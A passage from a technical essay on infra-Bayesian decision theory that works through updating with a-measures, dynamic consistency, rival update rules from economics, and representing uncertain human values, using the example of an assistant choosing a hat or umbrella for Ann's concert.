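to b. This moves the value of the excluded branches into the constant. The agent then subtracts h((1−1_Z)g) from every b and divides everything by the denominator of the formula.

For a single probability distribution, g makes no difference. Expected utility is then a sum over outcomes, so the numerator is

E[1_Z f] + E[(1−1_Z)g] − E[(1−1_Z)g] = E[1_Z f].

In the same way, the denominator is the probability of Z. The result is the ordinary conditional expectation, E[1_Z f] / P(Z). A Bayesian can therefore update without thinking about utility. With several distributions, the minimums in different terms may come from different distributions, and the terms with g no longer cancel.

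In return, the agent is dynamically consistent. For a fixed observation and a fixed g, only the first term of the formula contains f, so the updated value is the value of the complete plan minus a constant, divided by a positive constant. If two plans differ only in what they do on Z, the one that was better before the update is still better after it. Updating on two observations in turn also gives the same result as updating on both at once, provided that the agent uses the same g.

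One reader of the original presentation doubted that dynamic consistency was worth so much effort, arguing that people usually lack it and that an AI system may need to model how their moral views change. Kosoy replied that she saw no need for a weaker requirement when the theory already meets the stronger one, and that agents with limited rationality can be dynamically consistent too. Another reader asked why the agent in the coin example should defer to the view it held before the coin landed. Kosoy answered that guarantees for learning algorithms are stated relative to the agent's starting beliefs, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with those beliefs. She allowed that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning. Whether some other rule could do without g is a separate question.

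In most applications, g adds no preference beyond f. Aryal and colleagues set g equal to f, so the same function evaluates the histories that are still possible and those that are not. When an agent has several decisions to make, g also depends on what the agent would have done on the other branches. The amounts of 0.5 and 0.25 in the coin example were calculated on the assumption that the agent would have said "tails" after tails.

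### A choice that depends on what did not happen

Suppose Ann has a ticket for an open-air concert. The concert may take place in sunshine (outcome 1) or in rain (outcome 2), or the organisers may cancel it (outcome 3). The assistant has two forecasts and no basis for weighting them:

A = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and B = (0.05, 0.3, 0.65).

It can bring Ann a sun hat, worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, or an umbrella, worth 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. On the two outcomes in which the concert goes ahead, the hat's utility is f = (1, 0) and the umbrella's is f′ = (0, 1). If the organisers cancel, Ann's utility is g whichever item it brings.

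Then the organisers announce that the concert is going ahead. If Ann would have hated a cancellation, g is 0. The complete plan with the hat was worth 0.5 under A and 0.05 under B, so its lowest value was 0.05. The complete plan with the umbrella was worth 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B, so its lowest was 0.1. The denominator is 0.35, the lower of the two probabilities (0.6 and 0.35) that the concert goes ahead. The updated values are 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.143 for the hat and 0.1/0.35 ≈ 0.286 for the umbrella.

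If a refund and a free evening would have suited Ann perfectly, g is 1. The hat plan was then worth 0.9 under A and 0.7 under B, and the umbrella plan 0.5 under A and 0.95 under B. The amount to subtract is 0.4, the lower of 0.4 and 0.65. The denominator is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the updated values are (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5 for the hat and (0.5 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 0.167 for the umbrella.

| | g = 0 | g = 1 |
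|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of the plan with the hat | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Lowest value of the plan with the umbrella | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Denominator | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Updated value of the hat | 0.143 | 0.5 |
| Updated value of the umbrella | 0.286 | 0.167 |

So the assistant should bring the umbrella if Ann would have hated a cancellation and the hat if she would have enjoyed one, even though it knows there is no cancellation. The two forecasts and the announcement are the same in both cases.

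The reversal happens because the two plans have different worst cases. The worst case for the hat is forecast B, under which a cancellation is likely, and raising g from 0 to 1 adds 0.65 to the hat's lowest value. The worst case for the umbrella is forecast A, and the same change adds only 0.4. The lowest values are therefore 0.05 + 0.65g for the hat and 0.1 + 0.4g for the umbrella, which tie at g = 0.2. An assistant that knew only that g was between 0 and 1 could not tell which to bring.

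The updated pairs show where the information about Ann has gone. Each pair is listed here with λμ written out for sunshine and rain.

| | g = 0 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From forecast A | λμ = (1.429, 0.286), b = 0 | λμ = (0.833, 0.167), b = 0 |
| From forecast B | λμ = (0.143, 0.857), b = 0 | λμ = (0.083, 0.5), b = 0.417 |

The assistant started with a credal set, but neither update leaves it with one. With g = 0, the constants stay at zero, but the pair from forecast A has a λ of about 1.71. With g = 1, the pair from forecast B has a λ of about 0.58 and a positive b. If the announcement had excluded several outcomes, b would contain only the sum of their probabilities times their utilities. If the assistant later found it had misjudged how Ann values one of those outcomes, it would have to go back to the original forecasts to correct b.

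### Probability or importance

For a single distribution, the denominator of the update formula is the probability of the observation. In the example, it is 0.35 when g is 0 and 0.6 when g is 1, so it can't simply be a probability. Appel says that when g isn't zero, the denominator is better understood as a "caring-measure", which measures "how much value is at stake here". It is the difference between the best and worst guaranteed value the agent could get, depending on what happens on Z, when the value elsewhere is fixed at g. With g = 1, Ann's plan has a guaranteed value of 1 if everything goes perfectly at the concert and 0.4 if everything goes wrong, so 0.6 is at stake.

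If the agent starts from a credal set, the denominator lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the set's members give the observation. The utilities determine where in that range it falls. It equals the lowest probability when g is 0 everywhere and the highest when g is 1 everywhere.

The denominator also affects how the agent learns which of its hypotheses to trust. To update a mixture, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's denominator, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the caring-measure in place of the probability. Suppose the assistant gives equal weight to the pair of forecasts, taken together as one imprecise hypothesis, and to an exact forecast that gives the concert a 50% chance of going ahead. After the announcement, the weight of the imprecise hypothesis falls to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41 if Ann would have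 hated a cancellation (g is 0), but rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55 if she would have enjoyed one (g is 1).

Shah's summary reaches the same conclusion about the whole construction. He suggests treating a distribution that doesn't add up to 1 as a measure of how much we care about various possibilities, not how likely they are. He also says that the update makes sense only for a specified utility function, because otherwise it isn't clear what to add to b.

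Setting g to 0 does not avoid this. It means assuming that everything would have gone as badly as possible if the observation had not occurred. In a later instalment, Kosoy and Appel argue that g = 1 makes more sense for an agent that doesn't care about the other branches. The distributions that gave the observation the lowest probability tend to determine the updated values when g = 0, whereas those that gave it the highest probability tend to do so when g = 1. In the concert example, the two values of g lead to different recommendations, even though both are supposed to represent indifference to the other branches.

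### Later formulations

Kosoy and Appel's first version also allowed measures with negative parts, provided b was large enough to compensate. Its functions f had to take values between 0 and 1. Their later version needs only a-measures and allows any bounded continuous f. The update formula is the same in both.

The first four parts of Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, use only credal sets. The fifth, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, goes beyond the crisp case without using b. A *contribution* assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to at most 1. A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero contribution and every contribution smaller than one of its members. Gelb works with losses between 0 and 1, and the agent minimises its highest expected loss.

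If we write loss as 1 minus utility, a contribution with total λ has an expected loss of λ(1 − E_μ[f]), which corresponds to a utility of

λE_μ[f] + (1 − λ).

It is therefore an a-measure with b = 1 − λ, as though the missing probability led to an outcome with utility 1. Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresees that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. The model assigns no probability to a branch where the agent acts against the prediction, so that branch has zero loss and is never the worst case. The agent therefore compares taking only the closed box when it is full with taking both boxes when the closed one is empty.

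In this version, λ determines b, so b doesn't separately record what someone would have got on an excluded branch. In the concert example, the pairs produced with g = 1 have this form, since 0.583 + 0.417 = 1, but the pairs produced with g = 0 don't, since one has a λ above 1. Contributions can therefore represent the result of the g = 1 update, but this doesn't show that they make g unnecessary. A reader pointed out in the comments that Gelb's sequence doesn't discuss updating.

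Contributions make Kosoy's reply to Shah more precise. A supracontribution is a fuzzy set of distributions, in which the degree of membership of μ is the largest λ for which λμ is in the supracontribution. Suppose the agent's plan guarantees an expected utility of at least 0.9 if the true distribution is a full member. If the true distribution's degree of membership is only 0.5, the expected loss could be twice as high, 0.2 instead of 0.1, so the guarantee falls to 0.8.

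Kosoy and Pathak return to plain credal sets and keep utility separate from them. A learner repeatedly chooses among options. A hypothesis assigns each option a credal set of outcome distributions, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set for the chosen option. The learner sees the outcome y and receives r(x, y), where x is the option and r is a reward function it knows from the start. It aims to do nearly as well as the best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis. When outcomes and rewards are linear in a suitable sense, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm whose total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as √T. They also show that slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

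In a simpler algorithm from the same paper, the learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each option. It plays one option for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes it sees. If the average lies outside the estimate for that option, the learner enlarges the estimate to include it. This update does not involve the reward function or any g. However, the learner uses the reward function to choose which option to play, so the reward function still affects which outcomes it sees.

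## Whether imprecise beliefs can be updated without reference to utility

In the concert example, the assistant has to know how Ann would have felt about a cancellation before it can use the news that the concert hasn't been cancelled. A simpler method, which doesn't require knowing her feelings to update, is to condition forecasts A and B separately on the announcement and continue using maximin.

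### Conditioning each forecast separately

Given that the concert is going ahead, forecast A gives sunshine a probability of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833 and rain 0.167. Forecast B gives sunshine 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.143 and rain 0.857. The lowest expected utility is therefore 0.143 for the hat and 0.167 for the umbrella, so the assistant brings the umbrella, whatever the off-branch value g is.

If Ann would have hated a cancellation (g = 0), this agrees with the plan made beforehand. If she would have enjoyed one (g = 1), the plan favoured the hat, 0.7 to 0.5, but the assistant abandons that plan when it hears the news it had planned for. Any rule that ignores g must break one of the two plans, because the best plan under maximin depends on g.

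Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) point out in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* that information can have negative value when an agent doesn't follow through on its plans. Suppose g is 1 and the assistant foresees that it will switch plans. Hearing the announcement leads to the umbrella plan, worth 0.5, while packing the hat and not listening is worth 0.7. The assistant would therefore give up as much as 0.2 to avoid hearing the announcement.

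The same conflict arises outside infra-Bayesianism. In economics, *consequentialism* means updating that disregards what would have happened otherwise, and *reduction* is the assumption that a person cares only about which outcomes her plan yields in which states. Hanany and Klibanoff cite several results showing that consequentialism, reduction and some form of dynamic consistency, together with standard assumptions, imply expected utility with a single distribution. Anyone who uses maximin therefore has to weaken one of these three conditions or limit the cases they cover.

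Conditioning every distribution still has a principled defence in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002), which derives it from an axiom about sure amounts. If Ann would be indifferent, given the event, between an act and a sure amount y, then beforehand she must be indifferent between y and a plan that yields the act if the event occurs and y if it doesn't. The axiom holds for the hat with y = 0.143, since a plan that yields the hat at the concert and 0.143 after a cancellation is worth 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.143 ≈ 0.143 under forecast B, and more under forecast A. It holds for the umbrella with y = 0.167. So the rule does assign a value to the cancelled concert, but that value differs for each option and is never the value Ann herself gives to a cancellation.

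Pires concedes that the rule may look extreme, because the agent keeps using distributions that gave very little probability to what happened. She answers that a cautious person wouldn't reject a distribution until sure it was wrong.

### Fixing the off-branch value in advance

*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) studies a family of update rules in which the same act h determines what happens outside the event for every option. Given the event, f ranks at least as high as f′ if and only if "f on the event and h elsewhere" ranked at least as high as "f′ on the event and h elsewhere" before the update. Kosoy has said that this is her update rule, written as a ranking of acts without a-measures. She is right about the ranking, since the infra-Bayesian update with a given g also orders options by the value of the complete plan.

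The two rules differ in their choice of h, the outcome the agent would have received if the event had not occurred. As Pires explains, Gilboa and Schmeidler favour setting h to the best possible prize, as though the agent were always disappointed that the event occurred. They connect this choice with *maximum likelihood* updating, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the event the highest probability and conditions them on the event. In the concert example, an agent using this rule discards forecast B and values the hat at 0.833 and the umbrella at 0.167.

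| | Ann would have hated a cancellation (g = 0) | Ann would have enjoyed one (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan beforehand | umbrella | hat |
| After conditioning both forecasts | umbrella | umbrella |
| After maximum likelihood | hat | hat |

The infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 valued the hat at only 0.5, so it doesn't always give the same values as maximum likelihood. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the two methods agree for people whose preferences can be described both by multiple distributions and by a second theory, which uses non-additive probabilities. For example, suppose the credal set had contained every distribution with sunshine between 0.05 and 0.5, rain between 0.1 and 0.3, and cancellation between 0.4 and 0.65. Maximum likelihood would then keep the distributions with a 0.4 chance of cancellation, and both methods would value the hat at 0.5 and the umbrella at 0.167.

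A fixed h makes the update simple, but it protects only plans that yield h when the event does not occur. In 1992, Mark Machina and David Schmeidler proposed a version closer to Kosoy and Appel's, in which h is whatever the chosen plan would have yielded had the event not occurred. It requires the same record of the unrealised branches as the infra-Bayesian version.

Maximum likelihood and conditioning every distribution also have difficulty with complete ignorance, as Hill (2022) discusses. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's bias is constant, and its credal set contains one distribution for each possible bias. If the agent conditions every distribution, the probability of another head can still be anywhere between 0 and 1 after a hundred heads in a row, because each distribution holds its own bias fixed. Under maximum likelihood, a single head makes the agent certain that every later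 toss will come up heads.

### Letting the update depend on the decision

Hanany and Klibanoff keep ordinary credal sets and give up consequentialism. Their main example is an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow. The number of red balls may be anything from 30 to 50. A person learns whether the ball drawn is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. In the first version, a yellow ball pays nothing. In the second, it pays 1 whichever bet she planned.

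Under maximin, she plans to bet on black in the first version, because she knows there are 40 black balls. In the second version, she plans to bet on red, because she knows that 80 balls are red or yellow. If she then conditions every distribution, the probability of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7 in both versions. Black's lowest value is 0.444 and red's is 0.429, so she bets on black in both versions, contrary to her plan for the second.

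The remedy is to condition only some of the distributions. In the first version she keeps those with at most 40 red balls, and in the second those with at least 40, so her planned bet remains the best. Which distributions she keeps also depends on her other options. Suppose she can instead take 19/36 (about 0.53) whenever the ball isn't yellow. Her plans don't change, but to stick to them she now has to keep only the distributions with about 36 or fewer red balls in the first version and about 45 or more in the second, so the two sets no longer overlap. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that, for maximin in general, any rule of this kind must depend on the available options, even if it also takes the chosen plan into account.

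They also require less consistency than Kosoy and Appel do. Under their rules the chosen plan stays optimal, but the order of the other plans may change. They prove that no rule that always ends with a credal set and the same utility function can preserve the whole order. The infra-Bayesian update does preserve it, among plans that agree off the event, so it has to produce something other than a credal set. After the update with g = 1, for instance, the hat is worth the same as a sure 0.5, but a hat that gives Ann half the benefit is worth 0.417, well above a sure 0.25. Under a credal set, two options of equal worth would still be equal after both were halved. The update therefore needs the scale factors and constants in the a-measures. With them, the agent can update without consulting the menu, though it still has to consult g.

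### Rectangular credal sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both dynamic consistency and conditioning of every distribution by restricting the credal sets an agent may start with. They fix in advance what the agent will learn and in what order. A set is *rectangular* for that order if combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with conditional probabilities from any members, possibly a different one for each piece of news, always gives a distribution in the set. They prove that maximin preferences satisfying their other axioms are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the agent conditions every distribution in it.

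The two forecasts don't form a rectangular set, even with their averages added. Forecast A combines a 60% chance that the concert goes ahead with probable sunshine, and forecast B combines a 35% chance with probable rain. A rectangular set must also contain the crossed combinations:

(0.086, 0.514, 0.4) and (0.292, 0.058, 0.65).

The first combines A's chance of a concert with B's weather forecast, and the second does the reverse. Adding these two lowers the worst-case value of the hat plan at g = 1 from 0.7 to 0.086 + 0.4 ≈ 0.486, while the umbrella plan is still worth 0.5. The assistant now plans to bring the umbrella and, after the announcement, does so. It is consistent because it changed its plan to guard against a forecast that neither forecaster made.

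Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback in an urn example much like the one above. After the set is enlarged, a person who preferred the bet with known odds switches to the bet with unknown odds. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, but find it natural in others, where people form beliefs one step at a time. Their simplest case is a quantity that rises or falls by 1 each period, where the probability of a rise always lies in the same interval, regardless of what happened before. The set of all such processes is automatically rectangular.

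The bandit problems of Kosoy and Pathak have the same structure within each hypothesis, because the adversary picks a new distribution from the credal set every round. An agent sure of one such hypothesis could update without g, but an agent that gives weights to several hypotheses and has to learn which is true generally needs it. Kosoy has since said that good learning algorithms seem to matter more in practice than a good update rule.

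A set that is rectangular for one order of learning may also not be rectangular for another. Rectangularity suits an investor who sees prices arrive day by day. It is less suited to an assistant that decides whether to question Ann or check the forecast, since the assistant would need to settle the order before forming its beliefs.

The trouble can also arise when a rule doesn't take the worst case. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, examine a rule that weights the distributions and averages a transformed version of their expected utilities. They find that it can satisfy both consistency and consequentialism only under a condition similar in spirit to rectangularity.

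### Unanimity in place of maximin

Bewley's unanimity rule has no such conflict. For a distribution p that gives the observation Z a positive probability, the difference between two plans that agree off Z is

E_p[1_Z f + (1−1_Z)g] − E_p[1_Z f′ + (1−1_Z)g] = p(Z) · (E_p[f | Z] − E_p[f′ | Z]).

The terms with g cancel, as they do for a Bayesian, because we evaluate both plans with the same p. If every member of the credal set gives Z a positive probability, then all of them favour f after conditioning exactly when all of them favoured the plan with f before. The agent can therefore condition every distribution, ignore g and stay consistent.

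But Ann's assistant still doesn't know what to bring. The hat leads by 0.4 under forecast A and trails by 0.25 under forecast B, so the two options are still unranked after the announcement, as they were before it. One solution is Bewley's idea that a person in this position keeps what she has. Suppose the assistant used maximin to choose the hat plan when g was 1, and treats that plan as its default. Unanimity can't later replace the default with an option that was available all along, because an option better under every distribution would have had a higher minimum. The assistant then needs to remember only its plan, not g. However, the plan doesn't help if someone offers a raincoat that the assistant hadn't considered.

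If the agent instead uses maximin to make the final choice after each update, the conflict returns. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the credal set as a group of experts whose unanimous ranking maximin completes. To make the two rankings consistent, they add experts until the group is the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. The larger group agrees on fewer comparisons. For example, when g is 1, the hat plan is at least as good as a sure 0.7 under both original forecasts, but the group no longer agrees on this once it includes the crossed forecast that puts the plan at 0.486.

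### Whether a set of a-measures describes the world

Shah objected that something in reality ought to determine a set of a-measures. As an example, he imagined a sequence of bits in which the even bits come from a fair coin and the odd bits from another agent, whom one can't model but suspects of slightly favouring 1. A risk-averse person might make a small bet that an odd bit will be 1. Someone who simply reported her ignorance about the odd bits would have a credal set under which she should never bet on them. Shah wondered whether a set of a-measures that reproduced the small bet, if one exists, would mean anything.

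Appel answered that the agent has several hypotheses. On one, the odd bits are unpredictable, and on another they lean towards 1. Under a good policy, the agent would bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing. This is convincing for repeated bets, because evidence then determines how much the agent stakes. For a single bet, the agent has nothing to learn from, so the stake depends on its initial weights on the hypotheses.

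Kosoy had answered that a crisp set is a claim about the true distribution, and a non-crisp set is a guarantee of varying strength. She added that, for three classes of non-crisp sets, one can read the guarantee as a fuzzy claim in which each distribution has a degree of membership. The pairs that matter to the minimum all have b = 0 in the first class, λ + b = 1 in the second and λ = 1 in the third.

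A crisp set can be read as a claim when it represents starting beliefs, such as the two forecasts. Even then, an agent may have reasons to use a set larger than its beliefs. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the set of probability laws a person considers possible from the set that represents her preferences, which may also reflect reasoning such as planning backwards from the last decision. The crossed forecasts belong only to the second set. If the truth is in the smaller set, it is also in the larger one, so reading the larger set as a claim gives a true claim, but a weaker one than the person could make.

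The fuzzy reading applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The concert update with g = 0 falls into the first class and the update with g = 1 into the second. With g = 0.5, the pair from forecast A has λ ≈ 1.26 and b = 0, and the pair from forecast B has λ ≈ 0.74 and b ≈ 0.26, so the set belongs to none of the three classes. All three updates start from the same forecasts and the same announcement, so we need Ann's attitude to a cancellation, as well as the forecasts, to explain why they differ. Shah's demand is therefore reasonable for the set an agent starts with, but an updated set mixes a claim about the world with information about the agent's utility.

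Kosoy also reported an unpublished theorem that virtually any guarantee can be expressed in infra-Bayesian form. Suppose a designer lists increasingly strict requirements, each setting a minimum expected utility for every environment, and wants a policy that meets the strictest one possible. Under mild assumptions, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which maximin selects that policy. If the theorem holds, it explains why non-crisp sets are useful, but it also strengthens Shah's worry, because such a set may express what the designer wants guaranteed rather than what anyone believes.

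### Regret as an alternative

Kosoy mentioned minimax regret as another tempting rule. An option's regret under a distribution is how far it falls short of the best available option, and the agent minimises the largest regret across the distributions. Before the announcement, the hat's regret is 0 under forecast A and 0.25 under forecast B, while the umbrella's is 0.4 under A and 0 under B. The assistant chooses the hat whatever g is, because both options yield g after a cancellation, so g doesn't affect the regrets. If the assistant keeps the scale factors when it updates, the regrets stay in proportion and it still brings the hat.

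This does without g only because there is nothing to decide if the organisers cancel. If the assistant also had to plan Ann's free evening, its regret about that plan could be larger under one forecast than the other, and it would have to remember the regret under each.

According to Kosoy, minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the example with g = 0, we can give each forecast a constant b equal to 1 minus the best expected utility available under it, so b is 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. Maximin then values the hat at 0.75 and the umbrella at 0.6. Each value is 1 minus that option's largest regret. The reduction is sound, but it puts utility into the hypotheses before the agent has observed anything. If someone offered Ann a better hat, both constants might have to change even though the forecasts had stayed the same.

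### Agents whose concepts change

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the result on inferring the preferences of irrational agents, doubted that dynamic consistency was worth so much effort. He was considering an agent of limited ability that meets unfamiliar situations and makes fundamental, irreversible changes to its model of the world. The usual argument for consistency is that an inconsistent agent will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Armstrong observed that such arguments require the agent to return close to its starting situation, which an irreversible change seems to rule out. He asked for a weaker condition, under which an agent would not lose too much utility through inconsistency.

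Kosoy's reply, that there is no reason to weaken a condition the theory already meets, is persuasive as long as the outcomes and their utilities stay the same, which the proof of consistency assumes. Suppose Ann loved free evenings when the assistant made its plan, so g was 1, but she has since come to dread them. When the announcement arrives, consistency with the old plan requires the hat, while her present attitude favours the umbrella. The theorem doesn't determine which g the assistant should use. If the assistant had foreseen that she might change, it could have treated the change as one more observation and planned for it. Armstrong's cases are harder because the agent lacks the concepts to describe the change beforehand.

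Kosoy suspects that a simpler update rule, which forgets everything except the current situation, would lose little expected utility in environments where an agent can always get back to any situation. That would help an agent with limited memory, but not one that has to decide whether Ann's old or new view of free evenings should count.

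## Representing uncertain human values with infradistributions

After the announcement about the concert, the assistant's a-measures contain information about Ann's attitude to a cancellation as well as about the weather. But an infradistribution over the facts alone still can't represent her imprecise taste for c. The calculations that show this, and the repair that follows, are simple derivations from Kosoy and Appel's definitions, not theorems of theirs.

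### Two readings of an a-measure

An a-measure (λμ, b) values a function f at

λE_μ[f] + b = E_μ[λf + b].

On the left, f is the utility function, λ is a weight on the distribution μ, and b is utility the agent has already secured. On the right, μ has full weight and the utility function is λf + b. The two sides are equal for every f, so we can't tell from the agent's choices which description is right.

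If Ann would have enjoyed a cancellation, the updated pair from forecast B has λ ≈ 0.583 and b ≈ 0.417. The weight λ is low because B made the concert less likely than A did, and the constant b is Ann's credit for the cancellation that B thought likely. We can also read the pair as B's weather forecast at full weight, combined with a utility of 1 for the right item and 0.417 for the wrong one. The pair from forecast A has λ = 1 and b = 0, so under A the wrong item is worth 0. Someone who saw only the updated set could conclude that two advisers disagree about how much Ann minds having the wrong item, even though there was never any uncertainty about that.

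Weights can also vary by state. Take any distribution ν that gives every state a positive probability, and let w(s) = λμ(s)/ν(s). Then

λE_μ[f] + b = E_ν[w·f + b].

With finitely many states, we can rewrite every a-measure in a set using the same ν, so that they differ only in w and b. The product w(s)·f(s) is a state-dependent utility. For Ann's bet Y, let ν give each state a probability of 0.5. A p of 0.3 then becomes a weight of 0.6 on state 1 and 1.4 on state 2, and a p of 0.7 becomes the reverse. The same rescaling made it impossible to tell whether Finn was unsure about the states or about what winning was worth in each.

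### What the weights cannot express

None of these weights can be negative. If one function is at least as high as another in every state, then every a-measure assigns it at least as high a value, and so does the infradistribution. Suppose the assistant has entered utilities of 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee but suspects that Ann may prefer coffee. Every infradistribution over the states will assign tea in all states at least as high a value as coffee in all states, so the assistant can't express its suspicion by changing the set of a-measures.

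It also can't express doubt about how good c is. If it assigns c a utility of 0.5, then Ann's X and the even chance are the same function, 0.5 in both states, so every infradistribution gives them the same value. Yet Ann can't rank them. Weights that vary by state can change how much is at stake in each state, but they can't move c's utility closer to that of the best or worst consequence.

We can therefore redescribe imprecise beliefs about the two states as imprecise stakes, but we can't redescribe an imprecise taste for c as imprecise beliefs about those states. A learner that used a fixed utility function and represented all its uncertainty as a-measures over the facts would leave out some of Ann's uncertainty.

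### Adding the unknown taste to the state

The repair is to treat Ann's taste as one more unknown. Let x describe what happens, including what she receives, and let θ describe her tastes. The assistant uses a single function on the pairs,

f(x, θ) = u_θ(x),

where u_θ is the utility function Ann has if θ is correct. The function f is still fixed, but it can now rank tea above coffee for one value of θ and below it for another.

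In Ann's original example, θ is simply the utility of c. It is enough to look at the two ends of its range.

| | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | X is worth 0.3, Y is worth 1 | X is worth 0.7, Y is worth 1 |
| State 2 | X is worth 0.3, Y is worth 0 | X is worth 0.7, Y is worth 0 |

The value of X depends only on the column, and the value of Y depends only on the row. If the credal set allows any p from 0.3 to 0.7 with any θ in the same range, X and Y each have a lowest expected utility of 0.3, so maximin still ties them. Observing the state removes a row and settles the value of Y, while learning Ann's taste removes a column and settles the value of X. The assistant can use the set over pairs to work out which question bears on which option, provided it keeps the set and doesn't store only the minimums.

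This representation also covers linked pairs of beliefs and utilities. Ben becomes a distribution with θ = 0.7 and p = 0.3, and Cara becomes one with θ = 0.3 and p = 0.7. Their average previously looked like a utility for c of 0.42 in state 1 and 0.58 in state 2. It is now an ordinary distribution in which θ and the state are correlated, and those two numbers are the expected values of θ given each state.

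### What the construction assumes

When the assistant puts θ into the state, it assumes there is a fact about Ann's taste. This assumption holds for Dev, who values c at 0.6 whether or not anyone has asked him, but not for Ella, whose own utility for c ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. An assistant that modelled Ella this way would keep expecting an answer she doesn't have.

One solution is to let a single value of θ stand for a whole set of utility functions, which infra-Bayesianism can represent with an infrafunction. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* introduces infrafunctions, which generalise ordinary functions much as infradistributions generalise probability distributions. Its companion post *Infrafunctions Proofs* proves that suitably continuous concave functions correspond one to one with sets that are closed, convex and upper-complete. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*,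 who thinks of these functions differently, had the impression that Appel and Kosoy take the value of a lottery under such a function to be its worst-case utility over a set of possible utility functions. Under that reading, Ella's X is worth 0.3, and the assistant can be certain that her taste is imprecise.

The construction also assumes that evidence bears on θ. The assistant's hypotheses must assign a probability to each of Ann's possible answers or actions under each value of θ. If two values predict the same behaviour, as reward functions often do, watching her for longer won't tell them apart. Kosoy discusses a related difficulty in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the research programme to which infra-Bayesianism belongs. She wants agents to be able to value things they can't observe, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria. But learning is harder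 to guarantee when rewards are hidden. It is usually enough to rule out "traps", mistakes that the agent can't reverse, when rewards are observable, but not when they are hidden.

Kosoy objects to replacing the hidden quantity with its expected value given what the agent observes, because a guarantee about this average implies little about the universe the agent is actually in. The same objection applies to θ. If the assistant replaced Ann's two possible utilities for c with their average, 0.5, it would give her X rather than a 45% chance of the best consequence. This would maximise her average utility, but if θ is 0.3, Ann would be better off with the lottery.

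Finally, the off-branch value g becomes uncertain. In the concert example, let θ be 0 if Ann would have hated a cancellation and 1 if she would have enjoyed one, so g = θ. The assistant no longer needs to know g before it updates, because it can keep a separate constant b for each pair of forecast and attitude. Before normalisation, b is 0 for both forecasts when θ is 0, and 0.4 and 0.65 for the two forecasts when θ is 1.

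Suppose the assistant has no probabilities for θ and uses maximin over all four combinations. The lowest value is 0.05 for the hat plan and 0.1 for the umbrella plan, both at θ = 0. So the assistant brings the umbrella, as if it knew that Ann would have hated a cancellation.

Asking Ann doesn't fix this if the assistant follows the infra-Bayesian update rule. If she says she would have enjoyed a cancellation, the hat plan is worth 0.7 and the umbrella plan 0.5. But before she answers, no plan guarantees more than 0.1, because she may give the other answer. Switching to the hat if θ is 1 doesn't raise that guarantee. The denominator of the update is zero in this case, so the rule assigns no value to either item, and the assistant has no reason to act on her answer.

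Probabilities for θ solve this problem. Suppose the assistant gives Ann's two possible attitudes equal probability under either forecast. The hat plan then guarantees 0.375 and the umbrella plan 0.3, while asking her and bringing the item that suits her answer guarantees 0.5, an improvement of 0.125 over the hat plan. A range of probabilities for θ would also work, as long as it was bounded away from 0 and 1. An assistant that is completely ignorant about θ, however, cannot use her answer. To combine Ann's possible attitudes using probabilities, the assistant also needs to measure their utilities on a common scale.

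### Scales for different value hypotheses

Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about what a person values and has to choose between options A and B. Under hypothesis 1, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.2. Under hypothesis 2, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.25. Maximin picks B, whose lowest value is 0.2.

Adding 0.5 to both of hypothesis 2's numbers makes A worth 0.5 and B worth 0.75. Under hypothesis 2, B is still better by 0.25, and that hypothesis alone would lead to the same choices as before. But A's lowest value is now 0.5 and B's is still 0.2, so maximin picks A. The unanimity rule leaves the pair unranked both before and after the change.

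This doesn't happen when only beliefs are imprecise, because adding a constant to a single utility function doesn't change how a credal set ranks the options. With several utility functions, we can choose a separate zero point and unit for each. These choices have the same form as an a-measure, since adding 0.5 to hypothesis 2's utilities is the same as setting b = 0.5, and doubling them is the same as setting λ = 2. In a belief, λ and b may represent evidence and utility from excluded branches, but in a value hypothesis they may represent only our choice of unit and zero point.

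The rules below differ in how much they depend on that choice.

| Rule | Original numbers | Hypothesis 2 raised by 0.5 | Hypothesis 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| Maximin | B | A | B |
| Average with equal weights | A | A | B |
| Minimax regret | A | A | B |
| Maximin after scaling the menu from 0 to 1 | tie | tie | tie |
| Nash bargaining with a default | B | B | B |

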